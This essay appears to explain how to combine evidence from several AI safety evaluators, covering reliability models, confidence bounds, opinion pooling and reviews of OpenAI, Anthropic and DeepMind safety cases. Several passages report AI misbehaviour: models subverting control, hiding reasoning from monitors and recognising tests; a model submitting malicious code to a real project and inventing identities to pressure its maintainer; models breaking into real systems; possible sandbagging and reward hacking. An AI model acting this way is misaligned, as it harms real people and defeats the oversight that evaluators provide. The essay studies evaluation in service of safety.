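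In the simplest version of their model, a source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one answers at random and supports the hypothesis with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. We can either consult one source twice or consult two separate sources once each. If both answers support the hypothesis, consulting one source twice gives stronger evidence when

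(1 − r) × (1 − a) > 1/2

This requires the source to be unreliable more often than not, and an unreliable source to support the hypothesis less than half the time.

For example, suppose a fault-finding tool has a 30% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, raises an alarm 10% of the time. If we start from even odds that a fault exists and the tool raises an alarm on two separate tests for it, the chance that there is no fault falls to 2.2%. If the two alarms came from separate tools of this kind, the chance would be 3.5%. An unreliable tool would raise both alarms only 1% of the time, so a second alarm from the same tool is strong evidence that the tool is reliable, which also makes its first alarm more believable.

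Clean reports differ from alarms because an unreliable evaluator usually reports clean. If it does so 90% of the time, the chance of a fault is 40.4% after one clean report and 39.5% after a second from the same evaluator. If the second comes from a separate evaluator, the chance falls to 31.5%. The exception that Bovens and Hartmann found is therefore unlikely to apply to clean reports from red teams, but it can apply to alarms.

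François Claveau questioned the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. In a 2013 paper, he modelled them as biased, so an unreliable source gives the same answer every time. Repeating a test with that source adds nothing, and two fully independent sources are always better than one source consulted twice.

But Claveau found that the exception returns when sources are partly dependent. Two teams might share a method, so that both are reliable if it is sound and unreliable if it isn't. If each unreliable team is biased in its own way, the two would rarely agree by accident, so their agreement is evidence that the method is sound. With the numbers for the fault-finding tool, alarms from both of these teams leave a 2.2% chance that there is no fault, compared with 3.5% for fully independent teams.

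Claveau and Olivier Grenier later found further exceptions and concluded that the thesis is a rule of thumb at best.

These results are consistent with Littlewood and Wright's. When two pieces of evidence rely on the same assumption, their agreement can also change how credible that assumption is. The assumption becomes more credible if the agreement would be very unlikely were it false. But if the agreement would be at least as likely with a false assumption as with a true one, it doesn't support the assumption and can even make us doubt it more, as successful verification did with the specification.

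Schupbach focuses on eliminating rival explanations, which is a more practical way to choose evidence. In the 1820s the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jittering in water. One possible explanation was that they were alive. Testing more kinds of pollen could not have ruled this out, but Brown saw the same motion in particles of rock, which are not alive.

A developer could ask what besides safety might explain each clean report, then look for evidence that would distinguish that explanation from safety. The developer doesn't need to know the probability that the next evaluator will miss a fault, but someone has to think of the alternative explanation.

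### The four claims about subversion at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo agreed to assess four claims:

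1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. People or monitoring systems could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo Research argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published the previous month, that developers must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. This makes the four claims subclaims of a single claim that development can continue safely. If a developer has 95% confidence in each, the four 5% doubts could add up to as much as 20% doubt about the overall claim.

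Evidence from training, red teaming and internal use can also jointly support the narrower claim that a particular model has no tendency to subvert its developer. Each good result has at least one possible explanation other than the absence of that tendency.

| Good result | What else could explain it | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training records show no incentive for subversion | The model learned a goal that nobody meant to reward | Red teaming and records of internal use |
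| Red teaming elicits no subversion | The model recognised the tests | Records of internal use |
| Internal records show no attempts | The model had no good opportunity, or the monitors missed its attempts | Red teaming, and tests of the monitors |
| Monitors detect subversive reasoning in tests | Natural examples are harder to detect than the test examples | Methods that examine the model's internal workings |

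OpenAI acknowledges that models' ability to recognise tests has influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which covers an earlier OpenAI project with Apollo, reports that extra training reduced "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The training may have made the model more honest, but OpenAI cautioned that better test recognition could also have affected the results.

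Red teaming and records of internal use support each other well because each can rule out a reason the other might miss bad behavior. A model may behave well in a red-team test only because it suspects a test, and more tests of the same kind would do little to rule that out. Records of internal use could help because the model was doing real work at the time and had less reason to think it was being tested. Those records may show no bad behavior only because tempting opportunities were rare in the company's daily work, and a red team can create such opportunities.

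Evidence that people could detect subversive reasoning affects how much weight the red teaming and the internal records deserve. If a model could plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, red teams and monitors that read its reasoning might both miss it. In the 2025 project, OpenAI noted that its results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. Detectability is thus a shared assumption, like the correct specification in Littlewood and Wright's model. Evidence of detectability doesn't show that a model never engages in subversive reasoning, since a model might scheme constantly and be easy to catch.

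The result for internal use could even count against this assumption if it were too clean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a monitor is broken and raises no alarms at all. A working monitor would produce at least one false alarm in 95% of months. If a month passes with no alarms, the chance that the monitor is broken rises to 69%:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69

Assessors could check this by planting some subversion attempts for the monitor to find. Red teaming the models harder would not show whether the monitor worked.

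Training records are less exposed to hidden reasoning, because assessors can examine what OpenAI rewarded without relying on what the model wrote. This makes them a useful third leg. They are probably weak evidence on their own, since training can have effects that its designers didn't intend. Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.)

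Training records also help show whether a model's subversive reasoning would be detectable. If OpenAI had penalised a model for writing down subversive thoughts, the model might have learned to hide them. Evidence of such a penalty would weaken the assumption that red teams and monitors can rely on the model's written reasoning.

If all four claims must hold, even very good evidence for three of them can't replace evidence for the fourth. This may soon matter for Apollo Research's audit of OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, objected in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the audit's whole scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit,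 expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Suppose Apollo reached 95% confidence in three of the four claims but learned nothing about the fourth, which we had given a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all four were true would be 43% if they were independent, and could be as low as 35% if they weren't. If the four had instead been lines of evidence for a single claim, lacking one would not have lowered our confidence in that claim.

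### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR's assessment comes closest to providing a second line of evidence alongside Apollo's. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement for a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which would provide direct evidence on whether they could detect subversion.

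Apollo and METR may study the same run. According to Infobae, Chen said that Apollo's dispute also concerned access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If both groups study that run, they could check each other's conclusions, and their findings might overlap enough to help estimate what both missed. But those findings would provide little evidence about models that OpenAI trained in other ways.

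*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended). Transluce can also run some of its own evaluations.

A favourable review would make OpenAI's clean results more credible by supporting an assumption behind them, but it would not itself test whether models subvert their developers. If Transluce found that the evaluations omitted an important kind of deception, that would undermine any claim that relied on them to rule out such deception, even if every score was correct. The review could have much less effect on a conclusion Apollo reached with its own tests.

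Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If those researchers use the findings to repair a model, the model may become safer without anyone testing a claim about the repaired version.

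Goodfire could fill the most important gap in the other evidence. A method that detected signs of deception inside a model might work even when the model's written reasoning looked innocent. However, OpenAI has not given Goodfire a specific claim to assess, and Mother Jones found Goodfire's task the vaguest of the four. For now, the work looks more like a contribution to OpenAI's own safety research than an independent line of evidence.

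So the arrangement has one group investigating four connected claims, another that may strengthen the evidence for some of them, a review of OpenAI's tests, and technical help with training. Reports from all four would be useful, but it would be a mistake to multiply their chances of missing a fault as if all four had looked for the same one and found nothing. As thezvi points out, none of them is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and more evidence about the models wouldn't fill that gap. A model with no tendency towards subversion could still cause harm if staff ignored a rule about where to run it.

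### Can the total be a number?

Some engineers want to calculate a single figure for confidence in a whole safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a way to do this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters and resolve them or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence only after both checks, then work upwards to the main claim. The figures are subjective probabilities, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer assessors to agree on together.

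The same authors previously recommended multiplying the confidence in all the subclaims, or adding the doubts if the subclaims might be related. Adding the doubts is the more cautious method. It gives the Fréchet lower bound, the lowest confidence in the whole that is consistent with the confidence in the parts:

confidence in all n subclaims ≥ sum of the separate confidences − (n − 1)

If this is negative, the bound is zero. For four subclaims at 95%, the bound is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8, which is 100% minus four doubts of 5% each.

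Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either multiplying the confidence in each subclaim or adding up the doubts as a general method, because the results get too low in large arguments. With 20 subclaims at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 36% overall, and adding up the doubts leaves zero confidence. Both methods also treat two different tests for the same fault as two more things that could go wrong, rather than as support for each other, so better evidence can produce a lower score.

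The new method uses different formulas depending on how the subclaims are related. If they address the same concerns in different ways, combining them can raise confidence. For example, testing might rule out 90% of the concerns about a program, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) might rule out 80%. Together they rule out at least 90%, because static analysis doesn't bring back concerns that testing has removed. They rule out 98% if the methods are independent, and could rule out all the concerns if each covers the other's gaps.

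The cautious figure of 90% includes no added confidence from the second method. This makes sense if nobody knows how much the two methods overlap, since static analysis might rule out only concerns that testing had already removed. The 10% blind spot in the invented case had the same effect.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate the evidence from the conditions that make it relevant, which they record in a "sideclaim". They multiply the confidence in a piece of evidence by the confidence in its sideclaim. For example, if evaluation results would make us 95% confident that a model isn't deceptive, but we are only 80% confident that the evaluations cover the relevant kinds of deception, the calculation gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. A review of the evaluations, such as Transluce's review of OpenAI's, could raise the 80% if it is favourable.

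Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who work on system safety at NASA, published the best-known criticism of such calculations in 2017. They examined 12 proposed methods, most of which used Bayesian networks or related theories of evidence. By altering the inventors' own examples, they showed that the methods could give implausible results.

A simple average can go wrong in this way. Suppose a safety case has to show that a developer has dealt with ten hazards, and the evidence gives 99% confidence for nine of them and none for the tenth. The average confidence is 89%, but we have no reason to believe that the developer has dealt with all ten. The Fréchet bound avoids this mistake because it gives zero.

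Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method. Conservative bounds are an improvement because they hold however the subclaims depend on one another. But the bounds are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them, and those figures omit any hazard that nobody listed. The earlier check of the argument's logic is supposed to catch such omissions, but it relies on the assessors' judgement.

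New evidence can also make the figures out of date. In the example with 100 systems, testing gave 96% confidence in the safety claim. Someone who then treated successful verification as a second way of removing concerns would put the combined confidence at 96% or more, when the correct figure was 80%. The 96% no longer applied because it depended on the specification probably being correct, and after the verification result the specification was probably wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby use Bayesian networks for some of the more complicated connections, but this brings back the problem of estimating many probabilities.

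Graydon and Holloway also objected that supporters of these methods had rarely tested whether the methods give trustworthy results in practice. Even a method that avoids known counterexamples needs such a test. Researchers could, for example, give assessors safety cases for systems with and without planted faults, and see whether those who calculate a total make better decisions.

Avoiding numbers also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where engineers worried about how the seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

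How the four claims at OpenAI combine matters more than precise arithmetic. If we are 95% confident in each claim, a cautious estimate of our overall confidence is 80% if all four must be true, but 95% if each one alone would remove the same concerns. Apollo's argument supports the lower figure for the claim that OpenAI can safely continue development.

The calculation can also help assessors decide where more work would be most useful. If they are 95% confident in each of three claims and 50% confident in the fourth, the cautious total is 35%. Raising their confidence in each of those three to 99% would bring the total only to 47%, while raising the fourth to 80% would bring it to 65%.

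## What follows when evaluators disagree, and should they confer first?

A combined figure for several claims depends on the evaluators agreeing about how much confidence each claim deserves, and often they won't. If one evaluator finds a reproducible fault that two others missed, the fault exists, so there is no need to weigh their findings against each other. Weighing is needed when evaluators give different probabilities that a system has a fault, or disagree about how much harm a known fault could do.

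### One reproduced failure

In the invented case, suppose that A and B find no serious fault, but C, the weakest of the three, finds one that the others can reproduce. The claim that the safeguards have no serious fault is then false. A majority vote would still classify them as safe, and averaging would do little better. From their own tests alone, A would put the chance of a serious fault at 9.1%, B at 28.6% and C at 100%. These average to 46%, even though all three can reproduce the fault.

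This certainty comes from reproducing the finding. Suppose nobody has checked it, and C wrongly reports a fault in 1% of sound systems. C's report then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, and the clean reports from A and B multiply them by 0.1 and 0.4:

30 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.2

If the odds were even to begin with, that leaves a 55% chance of a fault, barely above the 50% before any tests. If C made this mistake with only one in 1,000 sound systems, the chance would be 92%. Clean reports from good evaluators can therefore cancel out an unchecked finding from a weak one, so someone should check the finding before the reports are weighed.

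C's finding also affects how much we should trust A. Suppose we had thought A's detection rate was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. A would miss this fault 10% of the time at the higher rate and 70% of the time at the lower one. Since A missed it, there is now an 87.5% chance that A's rate is the lower one. A's clean reports on other faults are therefore weaker evidence that those faults are absent.

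A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much a single finding can refute. In July 2026, the institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When Anthropic replayed one run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

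Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task in 9 of 43 runs, which refutes a claim that it stays within them, regardless of the other 34 runs. But the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models, so the finding doesn't refute a claim that those safeguards work. People can reasonably disagree about how often the model would exceed its limits in ordinary use, since the 9 in 43 rate comes from one kind of test.

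A single finding can also prove a count wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

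Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The scan detected all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But with only four examples, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is 47%, and even that assumes unknown incidents would be as easy to find as the known ones.

### Which reports still count after a repair

After repairing a fault, the developer can make a new claim about the repaired version. Reports on the old version still count if the repair did not change what they tested.

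Suppose A, B and C had all reported clean, leaving a 2.7% chance of a fault, and the developer then retrained the model. If retraining has a 10% chance of introducing a new serious fault and leaves the old ones as they were, the chance that the new version has a fault is

1 − (0.973 × 0.9) = 12.4%

The old reports still show that old faults are unlikely, but they provide no evidence about new ones. If A tests the new version and reports no faults, the chance of a new fault falls from 10% to 1.1%. The total chance of a fault falls to 3.8%, assuming that A would miss the same old faults again.

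After a repair, the evaluator should at least repeat the attack that succeeded. This is a weak test, because the developer may have blocked only one wording of the attack without fixing the underlying weakness. The evaluator should also try variations of the attack and rerun older tests on anything the repair could have affected.

A finding that a model can't do something can still hold after its safeguards change, but not after further training or the addition of powerful new tools. It also applies to weaker versions of the model, which should also be unable to do it. A finding that a model can do something doesn't carry over to weaker versions in the same way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR had tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A finding that the early version couldn't do some task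 would have applied to the released one as well. But METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times concerned a different internal model. Using it to judge Mythos 5.2, as thezvi does, requires an argument that the two models are similar enough.

Developers sometimes state in advance which models an assessment covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to cover future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, so METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that its conclusions don't apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview.

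A safety claim that holds only while a model lacks certain abilities can soon stop applying. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that some of those abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to add abilities that would invalidate its case. They recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

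### Three ways to combine probabilities

When evaluators give different probabilities for the same fault, a reader who wants a single number needs a rule for opinion pooling, which turns several people's probabilities into one. There are three common rules:

- **Linear pooling** averages the probabilities.
- **Geometric pooling** takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two evaluators is the square root of their product.
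- **Multiplicative pooling** starts from the prior odds and applies each evaluator's likelihood ratio in turn.

If o₀ is the prior odds and two evaluators arrive at odds of o₁ and o₂, the last rule gives

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

Suppose two evaluators start from even odds and each concludes that the chance of a fault is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Averaging their estimates gives 10%. If their evidence is independent, the multiplicative rule gives odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%, because it combines the evidence each evaluator found against a fault.

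| First evaluator | Second evaluator | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the evaluator at 50% has learned nothing. The multiplicative rule leaves the other evaluator's conclusion unchanged, while averaging moves it much closer to 50%.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that geometric pooling suits people whose opinions rest on the same information, and multiplicative pooling suits people with private information. Suppose a new log is a tenth as likely to exist if there is a fault as if there is none. If both evaluators read it, the pooled odds of a fault should fall by a factor of ten. Geometric pooling does this, but multiplicative pooling counts the log twice and lowers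 the odds by a factor of 100. If only one evaluator reads it, multiplicative pooling gives the right factor of ten, while geometric pooling lowers the odds by a factor of only about three.

The result of linear pooling depends on whether we average opinions before or after updating on new evidence. If both evaluators in the second row update on the log before we average their opinions, the result is 4.6%. If we average first and then update, it is 3.3%. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can have good procedural reasons behind it, such as giving each committee member a fair say, but not good epistemic ones.

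A reader might reasonably average two evaluators' probabilities in one situation, when the evaluators interpret the same ambiguous record in incompatible ways and the reader would adopt either one's probability if they knew its interpretation was right. The reader should then weight each probability by their confidence in the interpretation behind it.

Kenny Easwaran and three colleagues (2016) asked how one person should respond to learning another person's probability. They discuss a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is correct and asks a colleague, who is 96% confident. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, which seems wrong, since the colleague agrees. Their rule treats the colleague's opinion as evidence and multiplies the odds, which raises the doctor's confidence to about 99.9%, an effect they call synergy. This increase in confidence would be a mistake if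 both doctors had copied the dose from the same misprinted table.

The prior matters as much as independence. If both evaluators had started from a 10% chance of a fault, their final 10% would mean that neither had learned anything, and the pooled answer would be 10%. If they had started from 2%, each would have found evidence *for* a fault, and multiplicative pooling would give 38%. The same two final probabilities can therefore give a pooled answer of 1.2% or 38%, and a reader who isn't told the prior can't tell which is right.

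Evaluators should also say what information they used. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Any agreement between the reviewers and Anthropic would rest on the same information, so multiplying their opinions would count that evidence twice. METR's February review also used METR's own test results, so part of its opinion is new evidence.

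In practice, there may be no reliable numbers to pool. Two of Barrett's colleagues tried to estimate how strongly each of DeepMind's tests supported its claims. They found the exercise made them think harder, but the results weren't directly useful. The likelihoods were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The pooling rules are still a good guide to what a reader should ask evaluators.

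### The discursive dilemma

Sometimes evaluators give only verdicts, and a majority can then contradict itself. Suppose a system is safe if the model is incapable of serious harm or if its safeguards hold, and three reviewers judge it:

| | The model is incapable | The safeguards hold | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 3 | No | No | No |
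| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority calls the system safe while rejecting both reasons for thinking so. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars had already noticed in courts with several judges. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and decides every statement by the same rule.

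A panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the grounds and deducing the conclusion, which here gives "not safe". It can also vote only on the conclusion, which gives "safe". Voting on the grounds lets the panel explain its verdict, which is a practical advantage for a safety claim. But this method can be too pessimistic, because Reviewer 1 may be the only one who understands the capability tests and Reviewer 2 the only one who understands the safeguards.

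Asking reviewers for probabilities instead of votes helps a little. Suppose each reviewer gives 90% to a ground they accept and 20% to one they reject, and the two grounds are independent. Reviewers 1 and 2 are then 92% confident that the system is safe, and Reviewer 3 is 36% confident, for an average of 73%. If we average their confidence in each ground first, we get 43% for each and 68% for safety. The two methods still give different results, but both results are well below 95%, which we would not have seen from the two "safe" votes alone.

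It would be better to find out why two reviewers reject each ground. If Reviewer 2 has seen signs that the model did badly on purpose in its capability tests, Reviewer 1 needs to know that before anyone counts votes.

Real safety cases often give more than one ground for their claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues both that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. DeepMind's safety case states explicitly that the absence of either of two abilities would be enough. Barrett and colleagues list this either-or argument as one of the ways it departs from the usual structure of a safety case.

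### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that two parties can agree on a conclusion but disagree on the argument for it. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Because most of its autonomy tests were already too easy for the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

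The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so the survey would have given the same result whether all 16 employees thought this was impossible or 45% likely. METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, and thought the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers.

Another objection concerned the logic. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't *fully* automate AI research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, which might be dangerous too. Its verdicts on the three main claims were:

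| Anthropic's claim | Anthropic's reasoning | The claim itself |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted the last claim because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

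So this review is evidence for the conclusion of Anthropic's safety argument, most of it METR's own, but it would be misleading to count it as confirmation of the argument itself. The record of public use also didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

The August report led to a similar split. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement could matter more than the agreement, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

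No single example can settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence METR saw but couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements, although the group believed that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. A reader weighing that conclusion would want to know how much the team members disagreed.

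### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues did not end up agreeing with the developer, DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned AI needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness (some understanding of what it is and of its situation). DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

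Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. Each read it alone and noted concerns. The team then brainstormed ways the model could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters (information that removes or weakens the justification for a claim), and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case might not justify deployment.

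Their most direct challenge was to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two accidents that required no stealth count against it. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

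Because the premise uses the word "cannot", one good counterexample is enough to refute it. CrowdStrike is the better of the two because Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate harm. It would then have to explain why someone with the same access couldn't do as much damage on purpose.

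The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claims that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claims that it lacked them in real use. Two weak results could in principle combine into stronger support for the safety claim, since lacking either ability would be enough. But DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and if it was, both sets of tests could be wrong for the same reason.

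The review removed support for the safety claim, but none of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. A reproduced fault like C's, by contrast, would show the claim to be false. The reviewers also held the case to a high standard. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the case as the basis for a deployment decision, although they weren't sure DeepMind had used it for one.

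They had little contact with DeepMind, and a conversation could probably have resolved some of their doubts. For example, they couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

### What evaluators gain and lose by talking

Evaluators who confer can clear up misunderstandings and share defeaters, but they may also stop being separate sources of evidence. In the invented case, independent clean reports from A and B leave a 3.8% chance of a fault. If B instead hears about A's clean result first and adopts it half the time, then B misses 70% of the faults that A missed, up from 40%, and two clean reports leave a 6.5% chance of a fault.

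But A could tell B only where it has searched, so that B can concentrate on everything else. If B then finds three quarters of the faults that A missed, two clean reports leave a 2.4% chance that a fault remains. Sharing where they have searched can therefore help evaluators even when discussing their verdicts would do harm, although it makes the overlap between their findings less informative.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three ways sources can depend on each other, which are sharing evidence, sharing a background, and conferring. All three can produce the same correlation between reports, but they behave differently when circumstances change. In experiments, people tended to overlook the redundancy in shared evidence but seemed to judge the effect of shared backgrounds better. They also failed to notice that dependent sources are sometimes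 *more* informative than independent ones.

Bayesian networks, which Littlewood and Wright used for safety arguments, can represent each kind of dependence among a few sources. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the method fails even for a small social network, and that more computing power wouldn't fix it. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but people in a conversation influence each other. Nobody can yet use a record of who talked to whom to calculate exactly how much evidence a group's agreement provides.

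Kevin Zollman used simulations to study a related question, whether scientists do better when they share results widely. In his models, each scientist repeatedly chooses one of two methods, records how well it works, and sees the results of connected colleagues. Groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better method. In a fully connected group, a run of bad luck with the better method could persuade everyone to drop it, and then nobody would collect the data that could correct the mistake.

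Zollman's example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a method that made the bacteria hard to see. Few researchers pursued the idea again until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it, work that later won them a Nobel Prize.

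Red teams could make the same mistake. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in five. A team that tries it five times has a 33% chance of failing every time. If two other teams hear about those failures and skip the attack, the weakness stays hidden. If all three teams try it five times before comparing notes, the chance that they all miss it falls to 3.5%. This takes three times as many attempts, so it makes sense only if the extra effort is more useful here than elsewhere.

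Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested Zollman's result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that fewer connections helped only when the group was small, each scientist collected little data, and the two methods were hard to tell apart. When the problem was easier, more communication did no harm and produced agreement sooner. Outside evaluation is probably closer to the difficult cases, since it involves few teams, short tests and rare faults. This is only a weak reason to delay sharing discouraging results, because searching for faults differs somewhat from choosing between two methods.

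Experiments with people also give mixed results. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and had them answer each one five times. Some saw the others' answers between rounds. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) ran a larger experiment in which each person saw the estimates of only a few others. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate, because people with better first guesses tended to revise them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, that person could easily pull the group's average away from the truth.

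The two experiments had different results for accuracy, but in both, talking brought people's estimates closer together. A reader who takes a narrow spread as a sign of certainty will therefore be misled if the evaluators have already talked. The second experiment also suggests being careful about who is at the centre of communication. The developer is at the centre if evaluators hear about each other's work only through it.

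These participants were estimating quantities, and averaging improves estimates more easily than it improves a search for a hidden fault. If one red team shows the others a working jailbreak, the teams don't need to move towards each other's opinions, because the others can try it themselves.

### Sealed reports first, discussion second

A common compromise is for experts to record their views privately before discussing them. Delphi methods, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, work this way. Experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and revise their own estimates over several rounds. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of first estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion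 groups in five studies and less accurate in one. The other comparisons were ties.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar order for safety reviews, with individual assessment before group discussion, to avoid groupthink. Their experience is only modest evidence for this order because they didn't compare it with any other procedure, but the Delphi experiments also support it.

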